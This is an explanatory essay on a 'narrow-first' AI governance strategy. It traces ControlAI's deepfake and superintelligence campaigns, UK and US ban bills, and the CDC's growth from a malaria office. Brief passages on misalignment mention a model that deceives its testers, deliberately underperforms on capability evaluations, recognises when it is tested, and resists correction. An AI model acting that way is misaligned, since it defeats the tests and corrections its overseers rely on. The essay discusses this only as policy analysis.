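# Building narrow AI institutions first as a stepping stone to broad oversight

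## What the strategy claims and the steps it depends on

People who work on AI governance disagree about the order in which governments should act. Some dangers from AI are easy to describe, and hardly anybody defends them. For example, an amateur might use a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, a criminal might use an AI system to break into a hospital's network, or somebody might circulate a fake sexual video of a classmate. People disagree more about a larger danger, that very capable AI systems might one day act against human wishes and resist correction. Some advocates therefore propose to push first for a public body or a law against one of the agreed dangers, then widen it until it covers advanced AI in general.

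The plan has no settled name, but "narrow-first strategy" is a convenient label. The alternative is a direct campaign, in which advocates openly ask from the start for authority over all advanced AI, or for a ban on superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task).

### Narrow institutions and broad oversight

A narrow institution is a public body or legal regime that deals with only one named threat. Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at Texas Law, proposed two of them in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. The first would supervise access to AI systems that can predict how proteins fold or optimise genetic sequences, using strict security rules and monitoring. The second would be a federal programme to protect critical infrastructure, such as power and water, from cyberattack. It would include backup control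 systems with no connection to outside networks and a classified channel for government and operators to share threat intelligence.

Deepfakes are the third common example. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* defines them as AI-generated voices, images or videos, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. People use them for sexual imagery, fraud and misinformation. According to LSE's *The Deepfake Blindspot in AI Governance* (2025), existing rules largely leave the problem to online platforms, which have to label and moderate what their users post. An agency that enforced this labelling would be a narrow institution, with no authority over how companies train their models.

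Broad oversight is public authority over advanced AI that covers every kind of harm, including harms nobody has listed. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) describes policymakers as moving towards this idea when they consider regulating AI as a technology and not only its particular applications. An inspector with broad oversight could enter any company that trains a very large model and order it to stop, without first showing that the danger was biological or digital.

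Narrow institutions and broad oversight differ in mandate, meaning the tasks and powers that law, budget and superiors give a body. Some laws fall in between. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, required developers who spend at least $100 million on training to publish a safety protocol and take "appropriate" precautions against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The bill covered such disasters only if they came about through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or through a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. This scope is wider than a biosecurity office's because it includes systems that act on their own, but narrower than that of broad oversight, which isn't limited to a list of risks.

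The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) come up often in this debate. Each was called the AI Safety Institute, UK AISI until February 2025 and CAISI until June 2025. Both run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous.

### Why a body against misuse does not automatically cover misalignment

The dangers that people agree on are mostly cases of misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. Misalignment is different because the system itself pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. At worst, this leads to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system.

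An office against AI-assisted bioweapons could check who buys access to a model, require developers to train models to refuse certain questions, and make firms that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. The first two measures assume that the danger comes from a person with bad intentions. If it comes from the AI system itself, checking customers doesn't help, and trained refusals are unreliable because the training has gone wrong. DNA screening would still help a little, since a screener can block a dangerous order whoever or whatever places it.

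If-then commitments, a well-known form of safety rule, have the same limit. They require a developer to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if those protections are missing. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it. A developer could fully keep this commitment while the same model deceived the engineers testing it.

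Testing has a related weakness. A capability evaluation for misuse works tolerably well if the model does its best at the task, but a misaligned model may have a reason to do less than its best. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. Michael Dickens, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (2026) that it is increasingly common and defeats the purpose of the tests. That is probably too strong in general, since testers still learn something when a model openly fails, but evaluation awareness does make a clean result weaker evidence against misalignment than against misuse.

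The gap is narrowest in cybersecurity. Frazier worries about systems that find and attack weak points in infrastructure without human guidance, and he wants mandatory red-team tests, in which testers simulate attacks, for any system that can operate autonomously. Hardening a power grid against human hackers also makes it somewhat harder for an AI system acting alone to attack. A labelling rule for deepfakes provides no comparable protection, so the choice of first threat matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to widen the body's remit later.

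### The reasons for starting narrow

Supporters' simplest argument is that people already agree on the harm. In TIME's *To Stop AI Killing Us All, First Regulate Deepfakes*, Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, gave this as his reason for starting with deepfakes. Frazier makes a similar argument for biological and cyber threats. He writes that protecting Americans from new dangers has support in both parties, whereas cultural concerns about AI tend to divide people along ideological lines.

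A rule against one threat should also face less opposition. Frazier argues that a targeted rule appeals to both supporters of limited government and national security hawks, and leaves most commercial products alone. He argues that broad rules fall hardest on small firms that cannot afford a compliance department.

The dispute over the RAISE Act suggests that agreement on a harm can break down once there is a specific bill to debate. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, complained that writers who accept the need for targeted rules on catastrophic risk keep opposing the actual bills. His latest example was Frazier, who had objected to the act over the size of its penalties, the state attorney general's resources, its vague terms and a possible shortage of auditors. Salib replied that such objections would apply to almost any law. Frazier's position is at least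 consistent, since he wanted such rules to come from Congress and RAISE was a state law.

The third argument, about readiness, is what makes starting narrow a strategy. When a larger danger appears, a government with a narrow body already has trained staff, a budget line, legal powers and working relations with the companies, rather than having to hire, legislate and learn all at once. Dickens makes several versions of this point. Regulators who will someday restrict advanced AI need to know who can build it, so some form of monitoring has to come first. A safety standards body settles who will oversee the companies if a later law requires oversight. Duties to publish safety tests, along with protection for whistleblowers, make it more likely that alarming behaviour comes to light while there is still time to react. The Carnegie Endowment paper adds that voluntary commitments can be used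 to try out a framework and build consensus around it before regulators adopt it.

Dickens was writing about weak rules, which require little of companies on any subject. A narrow rule covers one subject but may require a great deal, as a criminal ban on making deepfake tools would. His arguments apply to narrow bodies only to the extent that those bodies gain information and skills that are useful outside their subject.

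### The chain of six steps

Put together, the strategy is a chain, and each link presupposes the ones before it:

1. Advocates win the narrow body. A legislature or government creates it, with staff, money and some legal power.
2. The body survives changes of government, budget cuts and hostile superiors.
3. Its mandate widens beyond the first threat, through the officials' own initiative or through new law.
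4. Voters and politicians go on wanting more after the first rule has passed, and do not treat the matter as settled.
5. The body's tools fit the larger danger, so that its staff can deal with systems that act on their own as well as with people who abuse them.
6. All of this happens in time, before AI systems are beyond anybody's power to correct.

Each later section tests one or more of these steps. The deepfake campaign is relevant mainly to the first step, the histories of older agencies to the second and third, and studies of public support to the fourth. The record of the British and American institutes is relevant to several.

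The six steps together are less likely to succeed than any one of them alone. The plan's chance of success is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If each of those chances were 80%, the plan would succeed about 26% of the time, and at 90% it would succeed about 53% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, and they leave out two points in the strategy's favor. A bioweapons office that never widens is still useful against bioweapons, and the direct campaign also depends on a series of steps, with fewer steps but a harder first one.

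A disaster might also push a legislature into broad oversight whether or not a narrow body existed. In that case, the body deserves credit only for the difference it made, perhaps a quicker start or better-informed rules. Dickens points out more generally that when strong regulation follows weak regulation, the weak regulation may have caused it, or a shift in public attitudes may have caused both.

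People who share a sense of urgency disagree about the sixth step. Salib points out that language models went from useless curiosities to elite programmers in about four years, and concludes that legislators should take whatever decent law is on offer. Dickens also thinks time may be short, but concludes that advocates should spend it on strong rules, because weak ones are unlikely to prevent catastrophe on their own. They differ mostly on whether modest and strong laws compete for the same effort. Dickens grants that sometimes they don't, since an organisation gives up little by publicly supporting a modest bill when no stronger bill is waiting.

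### How a mandate widens, or fails to

Political scientists have studied the third step for decades, though not with AI in mind. Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen's 2005 book *Beyond Continuity* lists ways that institutions change gradually, and Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* builds a general theory on that list. Two of these kinds of change matter most here.

In conversion, people turn an existing body to new purposes without a new founding law. The usual example is the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which grew out of a wartime malaria programme. Mahoney and Thelen argue that change can happen through the way rules are interpreted and enforced, because officials and others can apply an old rule in a new way. So a loosely phrased purpose in the first mandate gives officials more room than a closed list of substances.

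*Characterising institutional change* (2011), in its summary of Streeck and Thelen, describes layering as a process in which lawmakers add new elements on top of old ones, which stay in place while the whole gradually changes character. In 1958, for example, Britain's Parliament added life peers to the House of Lords, then a chamber of hereditary peers. Mahoney and Thelen put that reform in a sequence with the cut to the chamber's powers in 1911 and the removal of most hereditary peers around 2000. Over the century, the chamber changed from a bastion of the aristocracy into a notable defender of civil liberties. The example suggests that small steps can add up, but that they may take decades to do so.

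The threat to the strategy is lock-in, in which interests, habits and rules build up around a first arrangement and make it hard to change. A state pension paid out of current workers' contributions is a standard example, because switching to individual savings would make one generation pay twice. Lock-in is part of the study of path dependence, which Paul Pierson developed in *Politics in Time* (2004). Rixen and Viola's *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* describes path dependence as the idea that earlier choices determine which choices are open later. An office staffed by virologists, with a pathogen budget and a legislative committee that cares about pathogens, might resist a new duty to watch for deceptive software.

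Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Mahoney and Thelen report that important strands of the research treat true lock-in as rare. In their view, institutions do not perpetuate themselves. Those who benefit from an institution have to keep gathering political support for it, and it stays vulnerable to shifts in power. This makes the third step of the narrow-first strategy more plausible and the second less secure.

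### Allies who would stop at the first body

Only some supporters of a narrow body want it as a route to a broad one. Leahy does. In the TIME interview, he treats deepfakes and artificial general intelligence as the same kind of problem and calls his deepfake proposal a first step. Dickens values modest rules largely for what they might lead to, but prefers to push for strong ones directly. The originator of ControlAI's current lobbying programme rejects starting with narrow issues. In his early 2026 essay *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, he recalls that experts had advised his group to stick to "current issues", and argues that they were wrong and that campaigners should tell lawmakers outright about the risk of extinction.

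Others want the narrow body for its own sake. Frazier wants to control specific capabilities "rather than regulate AI systems broadly", and to leave what he calls boring AI, such as tutoring programs and scheduling tools, to existing law. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, considers the worries one at a time and concludes that most need no rules specific to AI. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* argues for rules on particular uses, with more expert staff in existing agencies. Salib wants a law against catastrophe and is sceptical of most other AI regulation.

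People can hold this preference without doubting the technology. Dean Ball, lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%. He nonetheless favoured layered technical defences and private governance, because heavy-handed regulation could lock in poor outcomes. People also cite the risk of lock-in, then, as an argument against broad oversight.

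A few writers take a middle position. In *Biosecurity State Capacity*, the Substack author oliviahelens favours as little regulation as possible, but thinks automated AI research might turn out to be a technology that, like uranium enrichment, nearly everyone would restrict. oliviahelens therefore proposes building the capacity to respond while leaving open whether anybody will need it.

These differences hardly matter while the coalition is trying to win its first body, but they do at the third step, when some of the people who helped create a biosecurity or cyber office become the best-informed opponents of extending it. Mahoney and Thelen note that institutions often come out of ambiguous compromises, in which people agree on the means but not the goal. A narrow AI body would very likely come from such a compromise, and its founders could expect to argue about its purpose again as soon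 as somebody proposed widening it.

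## The deepfake campaign of 2023 and 2024 and what followed it

Campaigners have already tried the narrow-first strategy on AI, starting with deepfakes. Their campaign ran for about half a year and won endorsements from legislators, but its organisers do not report that it led to a law. The same organisation then began a direct campaign on superintelligence, which allows a rough comparison of the two approaches in one country.

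### Leahy's proposal

Leahy described the plan to TIME in January 2024. He hoped that if politicians learned to deal with deepfakes, which nearly everyone opposes, they might also be able to deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.

Leahy wanted liability along the whole supply chain, so that anyone who developed, distributed or hosted a system that could make deepfakes would have to pay for the harm it caused and might face criminal charges. He compared this with the law on child sexual abuse material, which punishes the people who produce, distribute and host it as well as those who consume it. The interviewer objected that an image often doesn't show which system made it, so it would be hard to link a harm to a developer. Leahy replied that the law didn't need to catch every offender, because researchers who published a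 better deepfake tool ran no risk, and even a modest chance of punishment would change that.

Leahy hoped the campaign's principle that developers are responsible for what other people do with their systems would carry over to AGI. It would have done so as a legal precedent rather than through an agency. A liability rule has no staff who might widen it on their own initiative, so the third step of the strategy would have depended on judges and further legislation. Leahy also worried about laws that are symbolic but have no effect. This is a particular danger with popular causes, because legislators can get credit for passing a weak version.

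In the same interview, Leahy also made his larger demand, a moratorium on the most advanced AI training through a binding international cap on computing power. States would agree, at least for a time, not to build computers above a certain size or run AI experiments that used more than a certain amount of computation. He thought the cap was enforceable because computing power is easy to measure and only a few companies, all in law-abiding Western countries, could run such experiments. He called both proposals first steps. Strictly speaking, then, he was openly pursuing the narrow-first strategy and the direct campaign at the same time.

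### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI, a non-profit whose founder and chief executive is Andrea Miotti, ran the campaign that most closely matched Leahy's plan. Leahy did not run it himself. TIME introduced him only as the head of Conjecture, and *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) lists him separately from ControlAI's staff among the witnesses at Canadian parliamentary hearings. But the two organisations are close, and are probably best described as allies with the same plan. Gabriel Alfour, who originated ControlAI's later lobbying programme, co-founded Conjecture with Leahy.

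ControlAI ran its deepfake campaign from December 2023 to June 2024. Like Leahy, it wanted a ban that applied across the supply chain, because it considered the existing requirements on creators ineffective. It wrote a policy report and draft bills for Britain and the United States. In Britain, 64 legislators from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures publicly endorsed its policy, and a motion in the Scottish Parliament supported ControlAI by name. ControlAI also assembled an international coalition, mostly of organisations that did not work on AI risk.

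ControlAI does not list an enacted law among the campaign's achievements. Several countries have since passed laws against deepfakes, and the campaign may have added to the pressure for them. The campaign did not complete the first of the six steps, but this is only weak evidence against the strategy, since six months is a short time to pass any law and a longer campaign might have done better.

The campaign also ended before anyone could find out whether the coalition's members, who had joined to stop deepfakes, would join ControlAI in campaigning on superintelligence.

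### The turn to superintelligence

ControlAI's next campaign was about extinction. Its staff first briefed British lawmakers in September 2024, according to *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* (2026), or in November 2024, according to ControlAI's page about its British work. In March 2025, ControlAI launched the Direct Institutional Plan, under which its staff try to inform every relevant person in the democratic process about superintelligence and ask each to take a public position.

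In Britain, a ControlAI staff member briefs a politician on the risk of extinction and then asks them to sign a short statement. ControlAI's staff explain in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* that they wanted to build common knowledge. A public signature shows others that a lawmaker understands the issue and wants them to know it.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is milder than the campaign behind it. It notes that leading scientists and heads of AI companies have called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority, and says that superintelligence, unlike useful specialised AI, "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems, but does not ask for a ban.

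Alfour reported in February 2026 that ControlAI had briefed more than 150 lawmakers in little over a year, and that 112 had supported the campaign. In his experience, most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or the case that it could cause extinction, and once they have, persuading them is the easiest part. The difficulty, he says, is getting their attention and then finding something that each of them can do. He thinks most policy organisations mistake persuasion for the main obstacle, and so look for respectable topics.

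He also said that ControlAI had begun with short campaigns on the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes "to get things going funding-wise". These campaigns mentioned extinction among many other things. ControlAI then raised money for a long campaign on superintelligence, tried conventional lobbying with unclear results, and finally turned to direct briefings. On this account, the deepfake campaign helped ControlAI raise money more than it helped pass a law, which is a real benefit of starting small but not the one the narrow-first strategy promises.

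The deepfake campaign may also have made the later one easier, but the evidence is confusing. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza and a co-author, 2026) reports that ControlAI had no parliamentary contacts when it started its briefings in December 2024, yet it had collected 64 endorsements from legislators only months before. If those endorsements didn't help afterwards, that counts against the idea that small wins build lasting relationships. If they did help, the later campaign had a head start. Comparing the names of the legislators who supported each campaign would help to settle the matter.

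The deepfake campaign gained 64 supporters in six or seven months, or about nine to eleven a month. The direct campaign had 125 by early May 2026, or six to eight a month, depending on when it began. The deepfake campaign grew somewhat faster, but the gap is small for two such different subjects, and Alfour seems to have been right that politicians would listen to talk of extinction.

### What the signatures are worth

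On the forum LessWrong, a commenter who had checked the 112 names replied to Alfour that only about 35 belonged to members of the House of Commons, which has 650. The rest were peers or members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter then picked five of the 35 at random and searched for what they had said about AI. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the commenter found either nothing or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, or the effect of data centres on the climate. In the same month, 33 MPs had signed a motion about the harms of chatbots. The commenter concluded that a fair number of MPs dislike AI and that getting 35 of them to sign a statement isn't very hard.

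Alfour pointed to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026 that the campaign had brought about. In the 8 January debate, a peer urged the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in Britain, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The commenter was unimpressed, since the Lords have little power and debate several subjects every working day. Another commenter said that information may be enough to get politicians to sign a vague statement, but that they have to be persuaded of the whole underlying view to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money.

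The comparison by lgonza is more favourable to ControlAI and places its campaign among the fastest of nine in Britain at gathering supporters. Of the 125 supporters in May 2026, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had done the briefings, and nearly half of the politicians they met who did not already support the cause went on to sign. Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, had gathered 246 parliamentarians, but took five and a half years. Both lgonza and a co-author disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI was also able to comment on a draft.

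ControlAI's campaign still has far to go. A copy of its list of supporters from May 2026 contains 44 MPs, or about 7% of the House of Commons. By comparison, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which called for a law on climate change, got 412 MPs, or 64% of the House, to sign a motion between 2005 and 2008. Signing a motion takes an MP little effort, but around 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs and more than 100 organisations joined the coalition. The government announced a bill 18 months after the Big Ask's launch, and it became the Climate Change Act 2008.

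ControlAI also talks to people with less power than those the industry talks to. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the AI industry and its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI. Ministers control most of the time in the Commons, so a campaign that wins over backbenchers still needs the government to act, or at least not block it.

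### From a statement to a ban

*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) put the number of supporters at more than 125 by the end of July 2026. Some had already done more than sign, including Browne (2026), a former defence secretary who sits in the Lords. In a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, he argued that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, and concluded that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition.

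On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel went further and introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems and set up powers to monitor and control AI. According to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, it would also restrict the precursors of such systems, create criminal offences with possible prison sentences, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

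Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter is a better sign for ControlAI than the number of supporters. If most signatories came from the 93 or more Westminster supporters, a large majority of those supporters were ready to move from a mild statement to an outright ban.

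The government declined to back the bill, which the Commons scheduled for a second reading on 13 November. Out-Law notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. But *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was open to narrower measures against risks to national security. The direct campaign might therefore still lead to a narrow law, though one that grew out of an open argument about superintelligence.

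Burnham then changed his tone. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that controlling it would be the main aim of Britain's G20 year, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). 10 Downing Street's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* followed. It announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for international agreement on four guardrails, including that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, but did not propose a ban. It is hard to say how much ControlAI contributed, because Burnham credited his conversations with UK AISI and the heads of AI companies, and he was also thinking about a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

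In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced versions of a similar bill in the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced AI development until the department had staff and safety rules, and prohibit superintelligence. Both versions went to committees, and Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. ControlAI had briefed staff at more than 90 congressional offices by March, but that doesn't show that the briefings led to the bill.

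Neither campaign has produced a law. An MP has introduced the direct campaign's bill, while ControlAI reports only drafts from its work on deepfakes. But the direct campaign has had more time, a paid staff of lobbyists, and a year of alarming news about AI.

### The objection from candour

Some people who share ControlAI's fears think the deepfake approach would have been a mistake even if it had led to a law. Mikhail Samin made the general argument in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, which doesn't discuss deepfakes. He considers it dishonest for an advocate who worries about extinction to ask only for a rule against something more familiar, such as jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) or help with bioweapons. He also considers it needless, because politicians can follow the real argument.

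Suppose the advocate wins. Companies now have a reason to solve the named problem, and they may well succeed. Samin imagines one company spending $2 billion on stopping jailbreaks and another selling a service that removes dangerous biology from training data. Both keep training more capable models, because the law doesn't forbid it. Lawmakers supported the rule expecting the country to get the benefits of AI a little later, once the companies had fixed the problem, so in their view the companies have kept their side of the bargain.

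The advocate then has to reopen the law. According to Samin, the lawmakers must still be willing to listen, accept that there is a second, far larger danger, and want to help despite learning that the advocate had this danger in mind all along. Everyone else whose consent an amendment needs must also be persuaded, although by then many of them believe in the law for its stated reasons. The companies will oppose the change. Samin adds that a plan is bad if a newspaper article about activists infiltrating political circles would be enough to wreck it.

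The objection has two independent parts. The first is that lawmakers may lose trust, which can happen only if somebody has hidden a motive from them, so an advocate can prevent it by being open. The second is that lawmakers may consider the matter closed once they have passed a law and have other things to do, however open the advocate was. Whether they do depends on how voters and politicians behave after a first success, which researchers can study by experiment.

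Samin has since softened his position, and he added two notes to the post saying that it no longer fully represents his views. After talking to people who work in policy, he wrote in a comment that it might be fine to raise other risks to get access to lawmakers and then talk about extinction as well. He also thought it often better to open with a draft bill than with an explanation of the danger. He warned that lawmakers are polite to everyone, so the effort they spend on a cause is a much better measure of support than a meeting. By that measure, Sobel's bill is much stronger evidence of support than most of the signatures.

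### Whether the deepfake campaign misled people

The charge of concealment hardly fits Leahy, who told a widely read magazine that deepfakes were the first step towards dealing with AGI. It is more plausible against ControlAI's campaign material. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the campaign misleading. He said its web page greatly exaggerated the problem of deepfakes, cherry-picked statistics and appealed to mood instead of making arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith and that its main purpose was to slow down AI. Without the risk of extinction, he said, substantial AI regulation to address deepfakes would fail any cost-benefit analysis.

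Alfour denied that the campaign had misled anyone. He said the page Habryka objected to was written for the general public, and the arguments were in a separate report. He restated its main claims in plainer terms: deepfakes make scams and identity theft much easier, people use them to make pornography of others without consent, and the tools are so simple that private individuals are at risk as well as celebrities. He asked Habryka to say exactly which passages exaggerated, and to write out the case about costs and benefits. He said far more about the page than about the guess about motive.

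Habryka's charge of exaggeration is hard to assess because he did not name a particular statistic in that exchange. Alfour's own remark about funding somewhat supports the view that deepfakes were never ControlAI's main concern. But people can sincerely oppose a harm that is not their main concern, and most people regard nonconsensual sexual images as a serious wrong.

There is little sign that lawmakers minded. The complaints came from people in AI safety circles, and ControlAI went on to recruit politicians at a fairly similar rate for its new campaign. This is a mild test of the objection, because ControlAI declared its larger aim before anyone exposed it and had no deepfake law to reopen.

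### Backing narrow rules openly

A commenter under Samin's post argued that advocates can raise the risk of extinction and also push for more acceptable policies. Many advocates talk loudly about near-term rules and mention extinction as much as they think is useful at the time, while gaining experience and contacts for later. The commenter didn't expect lawmakers to feel deceived, because people in public life often say things out of loyalty to their own side. That last point is the weakest, because a politician who expects this from other politicians may still resent it from someone who came as a disinterested expert.

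ControlAI's recent work includes a better example. In March 2026, Sobel and other MPs proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a narrow law about protecting networks. According to lgonza, the amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The minister would also have to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that this could be the first law to define superintelligence. MPs who voted for it would therefore know that superintelligence was one of the concerns behind it.

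Eleven MPs sponsored the amendment. A version that left out superintelligence might have attracted more. But naming superintelligence removes a good part of Samin's problem, since the larger danger would already be in the law and nobody would have to reveal it later.

Openness does not address another of Samin's worries, that governments which hear how powerful a technology is may decide to invest in it. Baroness Berger, who leads the parliamentary campaign with ControlAI, told Ahmed that success would mean both formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and significant investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. The goals are compatible if the investment goes into specialised AI, as ControlAI would prefer, but a government could easily invest and neglect the threat.

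Hardly anybody in this dispute now defends the choice of deepfakes. The commenter who counted the 35 MPs was glad that ControlAI had stopped working on deepfakes, but disagreed with Alfour about the value of model testing and UK AISI. Alfour criticises people who put their effort into testing models or into institutes such as UK AISI without saying plainly that they fear extinction, and he thinks UK AISI's report on trends in AI was wrong to leave extinction out. The commenter considers it an open question whether more money for UK AISI and better tests would achieve more than a campaign for an international moratorium.

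## How an agency widens its own mission: the CDC

Leahy and ControlAI never secured a public body against deepfakes, so we don't know whether one would have widened its mission. The CDC did. It descends from an office that killed mosquitoes around army camps in 1942, and fifty years later its staff were studying cancer, smoking, violence and accidents at work. Officials made much of this change by conversion, without a new founding law. How much the CDC's history supports the narrow-first strategy depends on why the mission widened and what powers the agency had at the end.

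### A wartime office with an end date

The US Public Health Service failed to keep malaria out of the army in the First World War, when there were more than 10,000 military cases (Patterson 2016, *Looking Backward, Looking Forward*). When the country mobilised again, about 600 bases were in the South, where malaria persisted, so in February 1942 the service opened an office called Malaria Control in War Areas. According to Global Health Chronicles' *Malaria Control*, Washington had no spare office space, so the headquarters went to Atlanta, which was closer to the mosquitoes.

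The new office's task was also geographically narrow. The armed forces fought mosquitoes on their own bases, and the office was responsible for a one-mile-wide zone around them, because the main malaria mosquito flies about that far. State health departments ran the projects with federal money and guidance. By June 1943, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Malaria Control in War Areas 1942-43* (1943), the work covered 1,161 camps, factories and other war establishments in 21 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico.

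The office took on work beyond malaria almost at once. Its early projects included a campaign against the mosquito that carries yellow fever and dengue, and another against biting flies in Florida. In Hawaii, where the problem was dengue, inspectors who went house to house looking for mosquito larvae agreed to report leaking sewers and uncovered garbage as well.

The first formal addition was typhus. Rat fleas carry one form of the disease, and the Public Health Service had a small unit that showed towns how to keep rats out of buildings. In February 1945 the malaria crews had begun a large programme of spraying DDT inside civilian homes, and DDT dust also killed fleas. On 1 July 1945 the service moved its typhus work to the malaria office. Within a year typhus took up 18% of the staff's working hours.

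After the war ended, headquarters told its field staff on 28 August 1945 that funding for war malaria control had fallen by about half for the rest of the financial year. The office stopped work in 245 of its 307 war areas. Its managers moved people and funds from the camps to the civilian malaria and typhus programmes, but this was only a temporary measure. The staff wrote in their last annual report that the office was by its nature "destined to pass into oblivion" once peace came.

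Joseph Mountin prevented that. He ran the Bureau of State Services, the part of the Public Health Service that included the malaria office (MCWA), and he "decided that MCWA should do more than just malaria", as the director of the CDC's museum told Little (2022). MCWA's last annual report gave the reasons for a permanent successor. Insect-borne diseases such as plague were spreading into new parts of the country, and returning soldiers and air travellers might bring in others. In 1942 the nation could not find enough malaria teams to serve both its forces overseas and its population at home, and a standing organisation would keep that from happening again. Such work was also beyond the means of any single state, according to the report.

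With the support of Surgeon General Thomas Parran, the Communicable Disease Center opened on 1 July 1946. It had fewer than 400 employees, most of them engineers and entomologists, whereas the malaria office it replaced had employed about 3,300 people in an average month of its final year, counting field labourers. The U.S. Public Health Service left the new centre's remit open, writing that "the scope and magnitude of this enterprise remains to be defined by future events". Mahoney and Thelen would expect such a vague purpose to give officials room to interpret it.

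### Surveillance and the fear of germ warfare

Mountin told his staff that they were responsible for every communicable disease except tuberculosis and venereal disease, which had their own federal units in Washington, and pushed them to act accordingly. A short CDC history (1996), adapted from a book by the historian Elizabeth Etheridge, describes him as dissatisfied because his staff knew insects well but included few doctors trained to trace epidemics.

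Alexander Langmuir, who arrived in 1949 to head the epidemiology branch, filled that gap. Within months he had started a national disease surveillance programme, which continuously collected case reports so that staff could see where a disease was and whether it was spreading. Surveillance soon showed that malaria, which still took the largest share of the centre's budget, had disappeared from the country some time before.

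This episode is a small example of lock-in and how it can end. For several years the centre kept spending the most on malaria, the disease its staff knew how to fight. It had a plausible reason, since the National Malaria Eradication Program had begun in 1947 and its crews had sprayed houses more than 4.6 million times by the end of 1949. The spending lost its justification only when someone with different training counted the cases.

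The Korean War began in 1950 and raised fears that an enemy might use biological weapons against American troops or cities. Langmuir, who knew more about such weapons than anyone else in the Public Health Service, saw a chance to create a corps of young epidemiologists, which he already wanted. He proposed that they watch for a germ attack while investigating ordinary outbreaks. The Epidemic Intelligence Service took its first class in 1951. According to Thacker, Sencer and Jaffe (2017), in *Centers for Disease Control*, the class consisted of 22 physicians and a sanitary engineer, who agreed to go wherever they were called for two years. By 2006 more than 2,700 people had passed through the programme and carried out over 10,000 investigations.

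The service soon had a chance to prove itself. On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked, and within hours the Surgeon General announced a national vaccination programme. On 25 April doctors reported polio in a baby who had received the vaccine nine days earlier. More cases followed, and the government stopped the vaccinations. Langmuir got permission to set up the polio surveillance unit he had been asking for, and in less than a week his officers were producing daily reports. They traced the outbreak to one of the vaccine's five manufacturers, and vaccination resumed within weeks. Two years later Langmuir's staff used the same methods to track an influenza pandemic.

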